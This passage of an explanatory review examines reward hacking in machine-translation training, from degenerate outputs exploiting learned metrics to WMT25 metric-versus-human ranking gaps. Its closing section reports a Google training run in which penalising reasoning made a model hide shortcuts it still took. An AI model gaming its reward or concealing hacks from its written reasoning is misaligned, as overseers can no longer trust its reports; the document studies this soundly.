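A German–English model trained to optimise BARTScore repeatedly produced "Mallorca!". When Yan and colleagues used only the part of BARTScore that measures how well the output predicts the reference, the model learned universal suffixes, which are strings it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

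Minimum-risk training is good at finding universal translations because every input uses the same weights. A universal translation scores above the mean for almost every input, so once the model has begun to produce one, almost every update pushes its probability up. A correct translation gains probability mainly from updates on the one sentence it translates.

### Where the flaws come from

Yan and colleagues searched the English–German training data for the source of the hotel review and found many reviews with nearly the same meaning. Likelihood training on this data had made such sentences easy for the model to produce. BLEURT's training data came partly from the same sources and also included many artificially generated examples, which Yan and colleagues suggest is why it scores these sentences so highly.

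The results in other directions show that repetitive data can't be the whole explanation. This table gives the effects of training on BLEURT.

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −97% | −349% |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51% | −8% |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1% | +3% |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7% | +12% |
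| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −4% | +1% |

The German–English model trained on the same sentence pairs, including the hotel reviews, and did not collapse. Severe damage occurred only in translation out of English, so BLEURT is probably less reliable when it scores other languages. Yan and colleagues did not test their explanation directly by retraining BLEURT on more balanced data.

BARTScore's flaw seems to come from its design. It gives a translation a high score if the text is probable under BART, and simple repetition is very probable. Training on BARTScore caused a collapse in five of the six translation directions.

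### Likelihood training and combined metrics

As a first remedy, Yan and colleagues mixed the likelihood loss into BLEURT training for English–German. The results were best with a weight of 40% or 60% on the risk, when BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable while the learned metrics improved. A model that writes hotel reviews for every input gives the references very low probability, so the likelihood loss becomes large and training moves the model away from such output.

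Their second remedy was to train on two metrics together. The hotel review scores well on BLEURT but badly on BERTScore and COMET, so adding either of those metrics removes its advantage. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5% without lowering BLEU, whereas training on COMET alone had raised COMET by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%.

Yan and colleagues also measured repetition by the entropy of the output sentences. After training with BLEURT alone, the entropy was 6.58 bits, as if the model had used about 96 sentences equally often. With either combination, it was 11.55 bits, the same as for the human references. This is the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so practically every output was different.

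Yan and colleagues point out that their method can't reveal a flaw that all the metrics share. If every metric gave the hotel review a high score, all the curves would rise together. They also found that scores from metrics built on the same language model tend to rise and fall together. BERTScore and BLEURT both use BERT, while COMET and UniTE both use XLM-RoBERTa. Metrics built on different language models are therefore probably a better check on each other.

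### Output in the wrong language

Large language models can also raise a flawed reward by writing in the wrong language. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) trained models with about 3 billion weights to produce accurate, readable translations, using the sum of BLEURT and a readability score as the reward. The Japanese readability score is lower for text with difficult Japanese words, and a Llama model learned to avoid those words by paraphrasing the English source in simpler English instead of translating it into Japanese.

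For one source sentence, the English paraphrase scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation from another training run scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. GRPO would therefore favour the English text if both appeared in one group.

Ichihara and colleagues trace the problem to the different spreads of the two rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the advantage's correlation with each reward equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the rewards' sum. For rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward hardly affects training.

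Their fix, MO-GRPO, subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together. In a group containing only the two outputs above, each output would get +1 from one reward and −1 from the other. Both advantages would then be zero, so training on this group would no longer push the model towards English.

They also tried a simpler fix for English–Chinese translation, which was to heavily penalise any output that a language-identification program didn't classify as Chinese. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare each trained Llama model's translations with the untrained model's.

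| Training | Not Chinese, no penalty | Not Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, no penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 14.7% | 50% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 1.2% | 28.3% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation and failed just as badly, so the failure comes from adding the raw rewards. Ordinary GRPO with the penalty came within 2.5 points of MO-GRPO, but a developer must already know about the failure to add the penalty, which isn't necessary with MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues list as a limitation that MO-GRPO gives every reward the same influence, even if one is less reliable or less important.

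The same failure can occur without a readability reward. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation for languages with little translated text, so they scored outputs with MetricX, without reference translations. MetricX predicts quality from the source and the output, on a scale from −25 to 0, and its input does not include the requested language. When they trained LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual language model, with GRPO on this score alone, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. Giving every such output the minimum score of −25 reduced the share to 4.0%.

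GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group, but most reward models score each output separately and often give several translations the same top score. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, instead used a language model that reads all the candidate translations of a sentence together, compares them in writing, ranks them and then assigns scores. They trained this group relative reward model (GRRM) on Chinese–English examples and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another language model graded the resulting translations out of 100.

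| Reward in GRPO | Chinese–English | English–Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood training only) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Preference model, one output at a time | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Language-model judge, one output at a time | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

Training with the judge that scored outputs separately led the model to answer in English whatever the target language. This did no harm in Chinese–English translation, where English is correct, so testing only that direction would have missed the problem. The preference model's scores on these test sets barely differ from the starting model's, though it lost about 7 points on a harder English–Chinese set of idioms and slang. Yang, Cheng and colleagues nevertheless say that it failed catastrophically too.

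Accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicted how the reward models would behave in training. The preference model's ranking of existing translations matched the human ranking 62.1% of the time, close to GRRM's 64.4%, but GRRM was far more useful in training. Probably few of the existing translations were in the wrong language, so the ranking test would hardly have covered that failure.

GRRM only compares candidates with each other, so the best of a bad group still gets a high score. If every candidate were wrongly in English, comparing them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

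BLEURT, which had caused the hotel reviews, worked nearly as well as GRRM here. One possible reason is that the Qwen model rarely or never sampled a universal translation, and a flaw in a metric harms training only if the model samples outputs that exploit it. This would fit Yan and colleagues' account, in which repetitive training data had made the hotel review easy to produce.

### Repeated, added and missing content

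Liu, Ouyang and colleagues found that MetricX also gave high scores to translations that added or left out content. The smallest model they trained, with half a billion weights, learned to write the translation twice in every output. MetricX can also take a reference, placed after the translation in its input, so the second copy apparently acted as a reference that the first copy matched perfectly. Larger models didn't learn to repeat their translations.

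To discourage added and missing content, they match words in the source with words of similar meaning in the output. Precision (P) is the number of matched pairs divided by the output's length, and recall (R) is the same number divided by the source's length. The alignment score is 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a source sentence has 10 words, 9 of which match. A 10-word translation scores 0.9, while one padded to 15 words scores 0.72. They multiply this score by 20 and add it to MetricX, so the padded translation loses 3.6 points.

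The table shows how each part of the reward affected LLaMAX3-8B. BLEU here is computed on word pieces, and xCOMET is a learned metric that gives its minimum score to any output in the wrong language. Both columns cover translation from seven major languages. The reference translations averaged 62 tokens.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
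| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

After the language check, xCOMET was five points higher than before training, but BLEU was three points lower because the model still added content. If the researchers had tracked only learned metrics, they would have concluded that the language check was enough. Yan and colleagues had warned about this kind of shared flaw. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues therefore used BLEU to choose the weight of 20, although both learned metrics were better with a smaller weight. In a blind comparison, annotators preferred the new model's translations to the original model's in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani–Portuguese, with 34% ties, and in 51% for English–Kannada, with 39% ties.

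The word-alignment score also had a flaw. A word copied from the source matches itself, so the model could raise its score by leaving some words untranslated. The language-identification program often missed these mixed-language sentences, so the researchers had to add a second program to find the copied words and mask them.

### Reward models that go out of date

A reward model can be accurate when training starts but become unreliable as the outputs of the model being trained change. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) saw this when translating Chinese video subtitles into English. They trained a reward model to tell strong translations by GPT-4o from weak ones by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they wanted to improve. The reward model picked the stronger translation 99.5% of the time.

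They then trained the Qwen model with GRPO, and the reward rose throughout. GPT-4o's scores showed the model first catching up with the strong translations, then falling behind again. The model had started to invent content that was not in the source. The reward model had only learned to recognise the original model's weaknesses, which did not include inventing content.

Li and colleagues respond by retraining the reward model after each round of GRPO, using the translation model's latest outputs and some older ones. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings of the subtitles out of 5, and COMET-Kiwi scores.

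| Training | GPT-4o rating | COMET-Kiwi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 64.0 |
| Likelihood training on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.9 |
| GRPO, first round | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| GRPO, second round | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| GRPO, third round | 3.53 | 66.5 |

GRPO scored below likelihood training at first, but above it after one update to the reward model. The third round lowered the ratings given by GPT-4o again, although COMET-Kiwi scores still rose slightly. GPT-4o also wrote the strong translations, so its ratings may favour models that imitate its style.

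To make training more stable, Li and colleagues had the reward model predict BLEU as well. On English–Chinese news, BLEU fell from 31.5 to 30.1 after three rounds without this prediction, but rose to 39.4 after three rounds with it. COMET-Kiwi rose in both cases, to 71.9 without the prediction and 72.6 with it. As in Yan and colleagues' experiments, a signal based on matching words kept training on a learned reward from going wrong.

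### How far to optimise a learned reward

In Li and colleagues' first attempt, quality rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

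They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n sampling: d × (c − k × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (c − k × log d)

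Here c describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and k describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The gold score peaks at d = c/(2k) for best-of-n and at d = exp(c/k − 1) for reinforcement learning.

In Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling, the gold score is d(c − kd), where d² is the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. If c is 1 and k is 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted their results up to 60,000.

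Using larger proxies or training them on more data reduced over-optimisation, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training against the proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, then raising the proxy by 2 raises the gold score by 1 on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall. The gold score falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about the outputs it scores highest, as BLEURT was about hotel reviews.

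*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted those judgements with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for a preference for long responses did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

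Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

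σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The second term in the minimum comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best of N normally distributed values is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so even a perfect choice among the relevant responses can't do better than this with N = 2pM.

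The logarithm makes extra data much less valuable. With p = 0.01, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from 3.6σ to 4.2σ and the useful KL divergence from 6.4 to 8.7. Moving the model beyond that divergence brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. Their tests used best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of responses. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so developers can't apply the recommended value to GRPO unchanged. The formula also assumes that the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on the rewards. Li and colleagues' method breaks this assumption by collecting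 new comparisons on outputs that training has made likely, which may let it exceed the limit.

Developers can also stop training when some other measure gets worse. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite English sentences so that translation systems would translate them badly. The main reward was the drop in a predicted quality score, with smaller rewards for correct grammar and for keeping the meaning and length. After 2,000 updates, the rewrites were still varied. After 3,500, the word pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times in the test output, whereas the most common pair in the original text appeared 29 times. They chose the earlier checkpoint by monitoring grammar, naturalness and repeated phrases.

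Averaging rewards helped here too. Training against either of two translation systems lowered the average COMET score of the translations from 0.63 to 0.52, and training against both lowered it to 0.48. Using Sentinel, which predicts difficulty from the source sentence alone, as the reward raised the predicted difficulty of the sentences but also slightly raised the COMET score of their translations.

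Researchers can't tell from the reward alone when to stop training. Yan and colleagues used BLEURT as the reward and kept the checkpoint with the highest BLEURT score, but that checkpoint produced hotel reviews instead of translations. Earlier in the same run, COMET and UniTE scores had been rising along with BLEURT.

### Why answer checkers narrow the problem

For maths problems, an answer-checking program prevents many of these failures. No single text can get a high reward on every question, because the questions have different answers. The program isn't trained on examples, so it doesn't become less accurate as the model's outputs change. It also gives no reward to fluent invented content if the answer is wrong.

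A program that checks only the answer gives full reward to correct answers that the model memorised or reached through faulty reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess receives full reward a quarter of the time. Training can therefore reinforce bad reasoning even when the checker makes no errors.

The language check in *Mending the Holes* was limited in the same way, since it did nothing about the padding.

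Translation has no single correct answer for a program to check against. Yang, Cheng and colleagues point out that such open-ended tasks need a reward model to judge quality. A developer can add rules for known failures, but the rest of the reward still comes from a learned score.

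## Human judgements and reports from deployed systems

Because a metric can be wrong, the most direct test of metric training is to have people compare outputs from before and after it without knowing which is which. Most human ratings of recent systems instead compare finished products from different developers. These ratings measure how good a system is, but not how much metric training contributed to its quality.

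### A blind comparison of minimum-risk translations

Shen and colleagues picked 100 Chinese sentences at random from their test sets and asked two people to compare the likelihood-trained model's translation of each with the minimum-risk model's. The judges did not know which model had produced which translation.

| | Minimum-risk better | Equal | Minimum-risk worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 54% | 24% | 22% |
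| Judge 2 | 53% | 22% | 25% |

Excluding ties, the two judges preferred the minimum-risk translation 71% and 68% of the time. In Judge 1's ratings of 100 sentences, it led by 32 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way. This lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true lead could be half as large. Because both judges rated the same sentences, the second judge's ratings add less certainty than ratings of different sentences would.

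The paper gives an example of the errors that minimum-risk training removed. The source sentence lists the members of an American delegation, including two foreign-policy assistants from the Senate. The likelihood-trained model rendered these as a single assistant from a Chinese foreign office, while the minimum-risk model translated the phrase correctly. BLEU penalises such errors because the right words are missing, and people object to them too. BLEU and human judges are less likely to agree when both translations are correct and differ only in wording.

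The judges saw only Chinese–English translations, where minimum-risk training had raised BLEU by more than five points. Shen and colleagues did not run a human comparison for English–French or English–German, where the gains were about 1.5 points. Their result therefore doesn't show whether people would notice the smaller gains typical of stronger models.

The annotators in *Mending the Holes* (2026) also preferred a modern language model's translations after GRPO training. But the researchers had already corrected the reward to account for output in the wrong language and added content. Without those corrections, the annotators would probably have rejected most of the translations.

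### Hunyuan-MT and its four rewards

Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a translation model with seven billion weights, which covers 33 languages and is free to download. Tencent first trained it by likelihood on about 3 million pairs of texts, then on a stricter selection of 268,000. It then used GRPO with a reward made up of four parts:

- XCOMET-XXL, a learned metric.
- A rating by DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. Its instructions came from GEMBA, a method of asking language models to grade translations.
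- A terminology reward. A word-alignment program picks out important terms, and the reward rises with the share of them that the output and the reference have in common.
- A penalty for repetition.

Tencent added the terminology reward because XCOMET mainly measures overall similarity in meaning and can miss a wrong technical term. It added the repetition penalty after noticing that models began to repeat themselves late in reinforcement learning, and that this repetition could make training collapse. The model that Zogaj and colleagues trained with a quite different reward also began to repeat itself only late in training, so a developer who checks outputs only early could miss this failure.

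On WMT24pp, a test set for translation out of English, Hunyuan-MT-7B had an XCOMET-XXL score of 85.9, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 82.5. Tencent also had experts rate translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 4, paying particular attention to passages likely to cause errors.

| Model | Chinese–English | English–Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.225 | 3.222 | 3.223 |
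| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.253 | 3.203 | 3.219 |
| Hunyuan-MT-7B | 3.258 | 3.155 | 3.189 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.137 | 3.073 | 3.094 |
| Seed-X-PPO-7B | 3.139 | 3.033 | 3.068 |
| Google's translator | 2.841 | 2.101 | 2.344 |

This is a strong result for a small model. However, Tencent does not report the number of raters or a margin of error, so the differences of a few hundredths among the top three may be due to chance.

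Hunyuan-MT's XCOMET scores may be inflated because XCOMET was part of the reward, but these figures don't establish that. The two tests cover different languages, and on another test set, Flores-200, Gemini scored higher than Hunyuan-MT on XCOMET-XXL in every group of languages. Hunyuan-MT's lead on WMT24pp may come partly from familiar text, since Tencent's training data included earlier WMT test sets and WMT24pp extends one of them.

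Tencent measured what pre-training on translation data added, but not what reinforcement learning added. The experts rated only the finished model, so their scores can't show whether people would prefer its translations to those from the model before GRPO.

### Metric rankings and human rankings at WMT

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, provides a more independent test because teams translate texts they have not seen before and the organisers arrange the evaluation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems, of which teams submitted 36 and the other 24 were language models and online translators that the organisers ran themselves. The organisers ranked all the systems automatically, then had people evaluate about 20 for each of 16 language pairs.

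The automatic ranking, AutoRank, combines up to five scores. Two come from language models that grade translations using a version of GEMBA, and three from the learned metrics MetricX, XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL. For each score, the organisers subtract the median system's result and divide by the distance between the best system and the 25th percentile, so that a few very bad systems don't compress the differences among the others. They then average the results and rescale them to run from 1 for the best system to N for the worst of N systems. AutoRank therefore measures how far a system is from the best one rather than its place in the order, so a system with a score of 4.4 isn't necessarily fourth.

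For most language pairs, human annotators marked minor and major errors in each passage, typically about 100 words long, then scored it from 0 to 100. For English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, they marked and classified the errors, and a formula converted these into a score.

Tencent's entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs. The next table gives its human scores for nine of those 15. The ranks count the human reference translation as an entry. A range of ranks means that a significance test could not fully separate the entry from its neighbours.

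| Language pair | Tencent's human score | Best machine score | Tencent's human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| English–Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| English–Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Czech–German | 87.2 | 90.7 | 4–7 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English–Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
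| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

Human judges rated Gemini 2.5 Pro the best system overall, and it was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. Tencent's entry was in the top group for three: English–Italian, English–Korean and Czech–Ukrainian.

Tencent's entry was still a good system in most languages, so the metrics' main error was ranking it above better ones. People rated it above GPT-4.1 in Chinese, Czech and Russian, and it won 10 language pairs among open models with at most 20 billion parameters.

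The gap between Tencent and the best system was especially large in Icelandic and Estonian. This may be because learned metrics are less reliable in languages with less training data. BLEURT, for example, was less reliable outside English when Yan and colleagues trained on it. But Serbian doesn't fit this explanation well, since Tencent's entry scored 92.2 there, close to the best system's 94.2.

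### Why the rankings differ

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how Tencent trained its entry. The GRPO reward weighted BLEU at 0.2, XCOMET at 0.4 and DeepSeek-V3's rating at 0.4, and a KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. For each text, the system produced five candidate translations with different settings. A second model, trained with GRPO on the same reward, then selected one or wrote a new translation based on all five.

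XCOMET and GEMBA were therefore used in both the training and the automatic ranking, though in different versions. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains the entry's lower place in the human ranking. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality of a translation plus a bonus for some feature that readers don't care about, and two systems start out equal on both. If training raises the first system's quality by 1 and its bonus by 2, its score rises by 3. If the second system's quality rises by 2 with no change in its bonus, it scores lower than the first even though its translations are better. Using a related metric for the ranking doesn't help if it rewards the same feature.

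The organisers had expected this kind of problem. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which they published before the human evaluation, warned that its order might favour systems that use a metric to choose among their own candidate translations. One way to do this is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates several translations and picks the one that scores best on average against the others. It can exploit a metric's flaws without changing the model's weights. Kocmi and colleagues also saw other systems fall in the human ranking, at least some of which had used metrics for training or for choosing candidates.

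This evidence shows an association but is not a controlled test. Tencent's entry also went through extra pre-training and likelihood training on outputs from stronger models, and it combined several candidates. Human raters did not assess a version without GRPO. The fall in rank doesn't show that GRPO made the translations worse. They may well have improved, but by less than the metrics suggested.

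Tencent's technical report says that its models came first in 30 of 31 language pairs at WMT. That matches the automatic ranking, but the organisers had people evaluate only 16 of the 31 pairs. Zheng, Li and colleagues claim the top automatic score in all 31, but their table lists an AutoRank of 11.5 for Tencent's entry in English–Bhojpuri.

### Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri

In Egyptian Arabic, the automatic metrics failed for several systems. The four with the best automatic scores, including Tencent's, all received less than 4 points out of 100 from human raters. GPT-4.1 received 77.0, despite a worse AutoRank of 6.7.

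Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Reference-free metrics, like MetricX in *Mending the Holes*, usually don't receive the target language as input, so they can't detect this mistake. The language-model judges were told the target language but still gave Tencent's entry 75 and 76 points out of 100. The three annotators who rated the Egyptian texts agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.96. Their very low scores probably reflect the wrong variety of Arabic more than unreadable text, so a reader who wanted formal Arabic might have rated the same translations very differently.

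Training on the metric can't be the only cause, because an online translator and an off-the-shelf language model also scored about 2. But if the reward ignores the dialect, a model gets no higher reward for switching to it.

At least one metric penalizes copying the source text. Kocmi and colleagues used CometKiwi-XL to score human translations, copies of the source, and mixtures of the two. The human translations scored 0.55 and the copies 0.23. Text combining the first half of the source with the second half of the translation scored 0.38, about the same as half a translation alone. A model trained on this metric would therefore gain nothing by copying. The test doesn't cover fluent text in a closely related language, which is harder to detect.

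For English–Bhojpuri and English–Maasai, the organisers used only chrF++, because no one had established that the learned metrics work in these languages. In Bhojpuri, chrF++ ranked Tencent's entry low, and people gave it 1.7 points, compared with 94.9 for Gemini. In Maasai, chrF++ ranked Tencent's entry first, but this was little evidence that its translations were usable, since people gave it only 4.8 points. They gave the best Maasai system only 9.8 points, and even the human translation only 9.6.

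Averaging several metrics, as AutoRank does, helps only if their mistakes differ. The WMT metrics often disagree. When Kocmi and colleagues sorted the systems into ten equal groups for each passage, the most and least favourable metrics placed the same translation at least six groups apart in 24% of cases. This suggests that it would be harder for a model to exploit all the metrics at once, but they still shared a weakness in Egyptian Arabic.

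### How reliable the human ratings are

People disagree about translations too. On passages that every annotator for a language pair rated, the correlation between two annotators' scores was just 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.28 for English–Japanese. Each system received almost 400 ratings in each of these pairs, so its average is much more reliable than any single score, but small differences between systems still call for caution. For English–Chinese, the test found a significant difference between Tencent's entry and the winner, which scored 0.2 points higher, but not between Tencent's entry and Claude 4, which scored 1.3 points lower. The test ranks the differences on individual passages, so its results don't always match the averages.

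One annotator did all the English–Czech ratings, and another did all the Czech–German ratings. One person's taste may therefore have influenced each ranking, including Tencent's second place in Czech.

The instructions given to annotators also affect their scores. Annotators told to look for errors can give a high score to a translation that has none but loses the author's voice. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why literary texts received the highest scores of any type of text.

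Human references reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. For English–Chinese, the reference scored 82.1 and Tencent's entry 88.2. A metric that measures similarity to such a reference can penalise a model for improving on it. This is one reason to include a reference-free score in the reward, even though such scores have weaknesses.

Human ratings are also far too slow to replace metrics during training. The English–Chinese evaluation needed 7,524 ratings at an average of 96 seconds each, or about 200 hours of work. A GRPO run with 128 prompts and eight outputs per prompt needs 1,024 scores for each update, so that many ratings would be enough for about seven updates.

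### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can reward the reasoning as well as the answer. When Tencent rewarded only the final translation, its model filled the reasoning with generic statements about translating accurately, and the translations were no better than those of a model without written reasoning. When Tencent rewarded both, the reasoning became more relevant and the translations improved.

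In a case at Google, training on a model's reasoning had a harmful effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, which were forms of reward hacking, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any model that Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main figures.

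| Measurement | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to its frequency, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, the number of hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in wording about hacking must therefore have come from the model using fewer such words, and only a little from fewer openly explained hacks.

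The update rule explains how this can happen. Suppose a program gives 1 point to a solution that passes its tests and subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A group contains three attempts:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage over the group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +0.5 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.5 | 0 |
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | −0.5 |

Training shifts probability from honest attempts to shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention. The penalty favours honest attempts only if they succeed often enough, or if the program can also detect the unmentioned shortcuts. As with BLEURT's hotel reviews, the model learns what the score measures, which here includes the wording of its reasoning.

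Google also examined a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning from the scoring process, and the amount of wording about hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the penalty, rather than long training alone, made the wording less explicit. The comparison is weaker evidence about what caused the rise in hacking, because the quoted figures don't include the number of hacks in the comparison run.

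Google ran the experiment, defined the signs of hacking and chose which results to publish. A developer has little incentive to invent an embarrassing accident, but outsiders can't check how accurately Google's method recognised silent hacks. The figures also come from one small run, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a larger model or with another penalty. Dragan and Popa cite the case as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.
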